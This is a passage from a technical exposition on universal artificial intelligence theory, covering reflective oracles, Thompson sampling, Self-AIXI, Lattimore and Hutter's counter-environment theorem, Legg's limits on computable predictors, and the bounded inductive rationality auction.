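Bayesian players can fail if they have to learn the game as well as each other's policies. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The matcher repeats *up*, *up*, *down* forever and the mismatcher always plays *up*, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect to lose all future reward if it departs from its current policy, so neither tries anything else. This happens even though both priors give the true environment positive weight.

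*Thompson sampling* provides the missing exploration. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward, and then draws again. This policy is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best attainable value tends to 0 in every environment in the class. If all players use it, for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

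The players learn to respond well only in situations that occur, and they may respond badly in others. The result also requires prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle can estimate. AIXI's weights of 2^(−K(ν)) sum to less than 1, so an agent that draws from them directly would sometimes fail to select any environment.

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all queries and builds a table of answer probabilities. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, with probabilities in steps of 2^(−k). The algorithm tests the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and rejects it if the results contradict its entries. If no extension of a table passes, the algorithm changes earlier entries. It revises each entry only finitely often, so the answers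 converge, but it cannot determine which entries are final.

With this oracle, the Thompson-sampling policies are limit-computable too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* regards reflective AIXI as an underappreciated approach because the same construction gives it an anytime algorithm. The paper also identifies a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

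### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. At each step, it takes the action that would have the highest value if its later actions followed a mixture of policies. It updates this mixture as it observes its own behaviour. For its predictions to become accurate, the mixture should cover Self-AIXI's own policy. The 2023 paper that introduced Self-AIXI assumed this without giving a class of policies that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues give one using reflective oracles.

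Accurate self-prediction still does not ensure good decisions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The proof adapts the dogmatic prior and applies to any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The problem disappears if the number of steps grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to 0.

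The same paper introduces an alternative oracle for a *reflective universal inductor*. This is a mixture over programs that generate the whole history, including the agent's actions, and that can query the oracle about the mixture itself. The oracle answers whether the mixture assigns a probability greater than p to a given value of the next bit. As before, the answer may be random when that probability equals p.

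Unlike the original reflective oracle, this one does not assign outputs to programs that run forever. In exchange, all agents must share one prior, and for each output bit a program must fix a limit on its queries before making any. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so the paper uses agents that plan approximately, with growing horizons and shrinking errors. These agents converge to a subjective equilibrium, in which each responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can treat an agent's own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies of an agent may cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which a Nash equilibrium does not allow.

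### Computing the oracle instead of querying it

A program that queries a reflective oracle receives one bit. Computing the oracle would mean finding the probability of that bit, and Leike and colleagues show that this brings the contradiction back. Suppose a program could compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle to within 1/3. A second program could then use it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether the second program is more likely than not to return 1. The second program would return 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

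This program tosses no coins and makes no queries, so it always returns the same output. The oracle must therefore give its answer about the program with probability 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. But the program returns the opposite of the oracle's answer, which makes that answer wrong. Hence no reflective oracle is computable.

An environment with a halting oracle could defeat a reflective agent whose oracle is limit-computable, just as it could defeat a limit-computable predictor. It would calculate the agent's action probabilities and reward the less likely action. The reflective agent avoids this only because its class of environments excludes such environments.

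If a computable rule decides when to stop revising the provisional table, the resulting agent is an ordinary program with an ordinary counter-environment. Suppose it takes *up* with probability 0.51 where the exact solution is 0.5. The environment can compute that *down* is less likely and always reward it at that point. The agent's expected reward falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the best attainable reward rises from 0.5 to 1, which reopens a gap of about 0.5 between the agent and the best policy. This counter-environment is computable and therefore belongs to the reflective class, so Thompson sampling with a true reflective oracle would learn to earn nearly the full reward there.

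## How complex the environment is, and what a computable agent can still achieve

Every computable policy falls far short of the best attainable value in some computable environment, even if the policy is randomized. How much this matters depends partly on how unusual such environments are. A standard measure of this is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment. That length also determines the environment's weight in AIXI's prior.

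### The length and weight of the counter-environment

A program for the counter-environment consists of the policy's program and a few lines that compare two actions and return a reward. If K(π) and K(μ) are the lengths of the shortest programs for a deterministic policy and its counter-environment, then

K(μ) ≤ K(π) + c,

where c is the same for every policy. The environment can't be much simpler than the policy either. A short program can recover π from μ by checking which action would earn 0 after each history, so K(π) exceeds K(μ) by at most another constant.

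Suppose an agent's shortest program has 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters of plain text) and the extra lines take 200 bits. A simplicity prior with weights 2^(−K) then gives the counter-environment a weight of at least 2^(−10,200), or roughly 10^(−3,070). By the earlier derivation, a policy cannot be Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives its counter-environment positive weight, so this agent is not Bayes-optimal for this prior. But earning nothing in an environment with that weight lowers the agent's prior-weighted average reward over all environments by at most 10^(−3,070). Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the weights, so the same failure means the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

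Other agents can learn this environment quickly despite its tiny weight. Suppose a second agent chooses between two actions in the counter-environment by tossing a fair coin. To an observer who doesn't know π, the rewards look like coin tosses too. The counter-environment hypothesis predicts every reward with certainty, so each reward doubles its odds against the coin-toss hypothesis. It becomes the more probable of the two after about 10,200 rewards, or under three hours at one reward per second.

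The agent may also fail in much simpler environments. For example, a policy that plays 10,000 memorized random moves and then *up* forever needs a program of about 10,000 bits. An environment that always rewards *down* has a very short program, yet the policy gets no reward there once the memorized moves run out.

### Learning every simple sequence

Legg used program length to measure how general a computable predictor can be. His predictors output a guess for the next bit instead of a probability, and a predictor *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by only zeros.

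However, a simple predictor cannot learn all simple sequences. A program can generate a predictor's adversarial sequence by running the predictor and flipping each predicted bit, so the sequence is at most a constant c bits more complex than the predictor. If a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its adversarial sequence must have complexity above n, because p doesn't learn it. Therefore K(p) + c > n, so the complexity of p, K(p), is greater than n − c. With c = 200, a predictor with a complexity of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 10,200 bits.

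Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this limit. Of the programs with at most n bits, some number h print an infinite sequence, and the rest stop printing at some point. The predictor has the number h built in. After seeing k bits, it does the following:

1. Run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
2. Discard those whose first k bits differ from the data.
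3. Predict the next bit printed by the first remaining program, in a fixed order.

The search always ends, because h programs never stop printing. Once k is large enough, no other program prints that many bits, and every program with the wrong sequence has already contradicted the data, so the predictor is always right from then on. The predictor needs about n + 2 log₂ n bits to store h, or roughly 10,030 bits for n = 10,000, plus a fixed amount of code.

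This proves that the predictor exists but gives no general way to find it, because no program can compute h for every n. If the stored number is too large, the search eventually runs forever, and if it is too small, the search may stop before the right program has printed enough bits.

An adversarial sequence is built against one predictor, but Legg shows that a single computable sequence can make every predictor shorter than n bits err infinitely often. He defines a predictor that always copies whichever of these short predictors has made the fewest errors so far. In this predictor's adversarial sequence, every bit is the opposite of what the current leader predicts. If a short predictor stopped making errors, it would eventually become the permanent leader and err on every bit, so none of them can stop. The sequence has a complexity of only n + O(log n). The errors may be rare, though,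 because up to 2^n predictors take turns as leader and the proof guarantees each one only about one error per 2^n bits.

Sequences that no short predictor can learn must also take a very long time to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. It learns any sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. If no short predictor can learn a sequence, every program for it must therefore take at least 2^n steps to print the n-th bit for infinitely many n. For n = 100, that is more than 10^30 steps.

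This result is of little help in practice, because the short predictor in the proof is far too slow to use. The adversarial sequence for a fast predictor takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor's own predictions. Legg notes that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include time or memory, as long as flipping a bit takes little of either.

Legg also concludes that, when n is large enough, a formal system that proves only true statements cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose a program searches the system's proofs for such a result. The program needs only enough bits to describe the formal system and n, so its length grows like log n. If it found a proof, it could print the predictor, which would then have complexity of about log n. But such a predictor needs about n bits, which is a contradiction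 when n is large. He estimates that this happens when n is around 1,000.

Reinforcement learners have to predict rewards, so Legg applies these conclusions to them too. He infers that very general agents must be complex and that researchers cannot discover the most powerful ones mathematically. But the theorem only rules out proofs that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to a given complexity. Proofs about narrower classes are still possible, and Legg gives one for sequences that some program can print within 2^n steps.

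### Whether the world works against the agent

Lattimore and Hutter think their theorem is less of a problem for general AI than it first appears, because the counter-environment is a single environment about as complex as the policy, and the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. They concede that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the result could be a "complexity arms race without bound".

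Such a race adds few bits per step if each side can read the other's program. An opponent that runs the 10,000-bit agent and does the opposite needs 10,200 bits, and an agent that runs this opponent to find the winning action needs 10,400. After 100 steps, the latest program has 30,000 bits and must run the whole chain of earlier programs to make each choice. Although it beats the program before it completely, it still loses to the next one.

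An opponent can also exploit an agent without having its code, as in the matching-pennies tests of language models. Lattimore and Hutter's reply is convincing for the weather, which does not depend on how an agent makes decisions. It is therefore weaker for markets and contests, where other participants gain by predicting the agent and may find a simple pattern to exploit.

Philosophers discussed such contests much earlier. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an avoider who wants above all to do something other than what a predictor expects. The avoider has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies. If it implies that the avoider will take a certain option, the avoider takes another. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. The avoider defeats the predictor much as an adversarial sequence defeats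 a learner.

Scriven's avoider works out the prediction and never matches it, whereas a random choice among n options matches it with probability 1/n. The avoider can also avoid the predictions of n − 1 predictors at once, because they leave at least one option unpredicted. Scriven compares the result to Gödel's theorem. More knowledge makes new predictions possible, but an avoider with the same knowledge can falsify some of them.

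Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, and the avoider has to work out what the predictor will conclude. If each does this by simulating the other in full, each needs more steps than the other, which is impossible. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. If both have unlimited time, neither ever finishes.

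Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider that it cannot predict. They reject the stronger claim that there is a single avoider that no predictor can predict. Their objection does not apply to Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which makes the weaker kind of claim by constructing a different environment for each policy. The theorem also sets no deadline for the environment. In a real contest with a deadline, an opponent that relies on simulating the agent needs enough computing power to finish in time.

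### Matching pennies between programs

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) study a mathematical version of this contest, in which two programs play matching pennies forever. Before each round, both programs receive a record of which earlier rounds were matches. A player's score is the long-run share of rounds it wins. The matcher is like an agent trying to find the action that is rewarded, and the mismatcher is like its counter-environment.

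If both programs must always halt, the game has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their programs at random. Suppose the matcher knows the probabilities with which the mismatcher chooses its program. Some finite list of halting programs then contains the chosen one with probability at least 0.99. The matcher's program stores this list and copies the first program on it until it loses a round, then the second until it loses again, and so on. If the mismatcher uses the 50th program, the matcher loses at most 49 rounds. The mismatcher can use the same method with the bits reversed, so whichever player can respond to the other's probabilities has at least a 0.99 chance of winning all but finitely many rounds.

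Brand and Dowe also consider programs that may run forever, and count a failure to halt as the answer 0. The matcher can then work through a list of all programs and lose only finitely many rounds against any opponent. The mismatcher cannot do the same, because it would have to answer 1 whenever the program it simulates runs forever, and no program can always detect that.

This result is consistent with the theorem that every computable policy fails somewhere, because the matcher's program is not a computable policy. It may run forever in some rounds, which gives an answer only because the rules of the game count it as one. A real player would need a deadline after which it answers 0. If the deadline is computable, the program always halts, so a mismatcher can run it and answer the opposite in every round.

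### Classes in which a program can succeed

Lattimore and Hutter's incomputable policy depends on finding the first computable environment that fits the history, which no program can do in general. The problem disappears for a smaller class of environments if a program can list them all and each one is computable. They say that a program with access to random bits can then follow their policy.

One example is the class of deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards. With two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 256 possible tables of transitions and rewards. One of them is the alternating environment from the six-round table, where the simple learner failed. With five states there are 10 billion tables, and the class has no upper limit on the number of states. The agent succeeds in every environment in this class, which does not include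 its own counter-environment.

Success in the limit may come too late to be useful. An agent that always uses the first table that fits may have to rule out a huge number of wrong tables before it reaches the right one. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that people usually care about more immediate behaviour, and expect results about it to be hard to obtain.

Legg considers restricting sequences by how long they take to compute. If only the sequences have a time limit, a predictor with enough time can learn all of them, and the problem becomes trivial. Limiting the memory of the program that generates the sequence has the same effect. Legg suggests also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns, though he expects this to be much harder to analyse.

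### Guarantees without a true hypothesis

A guarantee for a restricted class of environments does not cover environments outside it. Prediction is partly an exception, because the bound on a mixture's log loss relative to each of its hypotheses holds even if every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to trusting experts according to their past success. The problems they list that can still occur include probabilities that don't match frequencies and weights that swing back and forth forever, as they did for the agent that considered only the bandits U and D.

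The guarantee does not carry over to rewards. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that its class of environments includes the true one. A predictor sees every bit regardless of what it predicted, so every bit tests all its hypotheses, whereas an agent sees only the reward for the action it took. For example, the earlier agent that never tries *down* has no log loss, because all its hypotheses predict the same reward for *up*, but it may lose half the attainable reward.

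An agent smaller than its world cannot rely on having a true hypothesis. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the world as one large computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which the agent occupies a finite region. They prove that some sequences of inputs and outputs are impossible for any such agent. For example, an agent with b bits of memory that always receives the same input must start repeating itself within 2^b steps, so it cannot output 1 at exactly the square-numbered steps forever, though a very short program with unlimited memory can. Limited memory therefore makes real agents fail in some simple environments, even without diagonalization.

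Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but only if its goal is to seek experiences that it cannot predict with its current knowledge but could predict by continuing to learn. This does not imply that continued learning leads to high reward in general. In their model, a world that can simulate any program has enough room for a second copy of the agent, which an adversarial environment would run.

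### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard that computable agents can meet in every environment. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and estimates the reward it will receive, which lies between 0 and 1. The theory ignores the choice's effects on later rounds.

A hypothesis here is a source of advice, not a model of the environment. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward, for example "take *up* and receive 0.5". The agent *tests* a hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward the agent received in these tests minus the total the hypothesis promised in them.

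The standard has two requirements:

- *No overestimation:* in the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- *Coverage:* if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, tests must justify ignoring it. Its record must fall without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that resembles the counter-environment but has a safe option. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in that round and 0 otherwise, so taking the risky option always pays 0. An agent that always knew the values of both options could not choose the better one, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more.

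| Advice | Promise | Reward when tested | Record after 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take the safe option | 0.7 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Take the risky option | 1 | 0 | −10 |

Following the first piece of advice always yields the promised reward, so its record cannot get worse. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires taking the safe option almost always. It must keep testing the other two pieces of advice, but less and less often.

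A program can meet the standard by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as the estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always build up enough wealth for another test.

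Suppose the risky advice is first on the list and the only other hypothesis in the auction is the safe advice, which promises 0.5. The risky advice receives a total allowance of about 14.4 over a million rounds. Each failed test uses up at least 0.5 of that allowance, except for one at an initial bid of 0, so the agent tests the risky advice fewer than 30 times.

In the original counter-environment, an agent that meets the standard may earn nothing forever, even though another policy would earn 1 in every round. Every action the agent takes earns 0, so every hypothesis it tests earns 0. The winners of the auction can then pay only with their allowances, which add up to less than 24 over a million rounds, so the agent's average estimate is below 0.00003. The agent meets the standard because it doesn't overestimate in the long run and every hypothesis that keeps promising more builds up a bad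 record.

The best advice would be to take an option that the agent does not take, with a promised reward of 1. The agent can never test this advice, because testing it would mean taking that option. An agent that keeps estimating less than 1 therefore cannot cover a class that contains this advice. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that the agent must be harder to compute than the hypotheses it covers. If the class contains all hypotheses computable within a certain time, up to a constant factor, then the agent cannot be computed within that time. The auction exceeds that time only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The diagonal argument thus limits how much advice the agent can cover, but the agent can still meet the standard.

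If an agent that meets the standard can efficiently identify an option that always pays at least some known amount, it will earn at least that much on average. It will also earn at least the average payoff of an option whose results look random to it. For example, it learns to value a bet on remote binary digits of π at 1/2 if it cannot predict those digits better than chance.

Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately do not require low regret. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the rewards depend on the probability p that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option gives 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because the second would have given 1. Always taking the second reduces regret to zero, but it also reduces the agent's expected reward to 1/4, the lowest possible.

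They also do not require the agent to choose at random, although tossing a coin would earn about 1/2 in a counter-environment with two actions. They concede that artificial agents can almost always find randomness that others cannot predict, but think that a theory of rational choice should not depend on having it. In practice, this is a weakness of the standard, because an agent can meet it and still earn nothing when a coin toss would help.

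The standard also guarantees little against other learners. Two agents that meet it can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the current round. In matching pennies, no fixed action guarantees more than 0, so both agents can meet the standard while one wins 99 per cent of the rounds.
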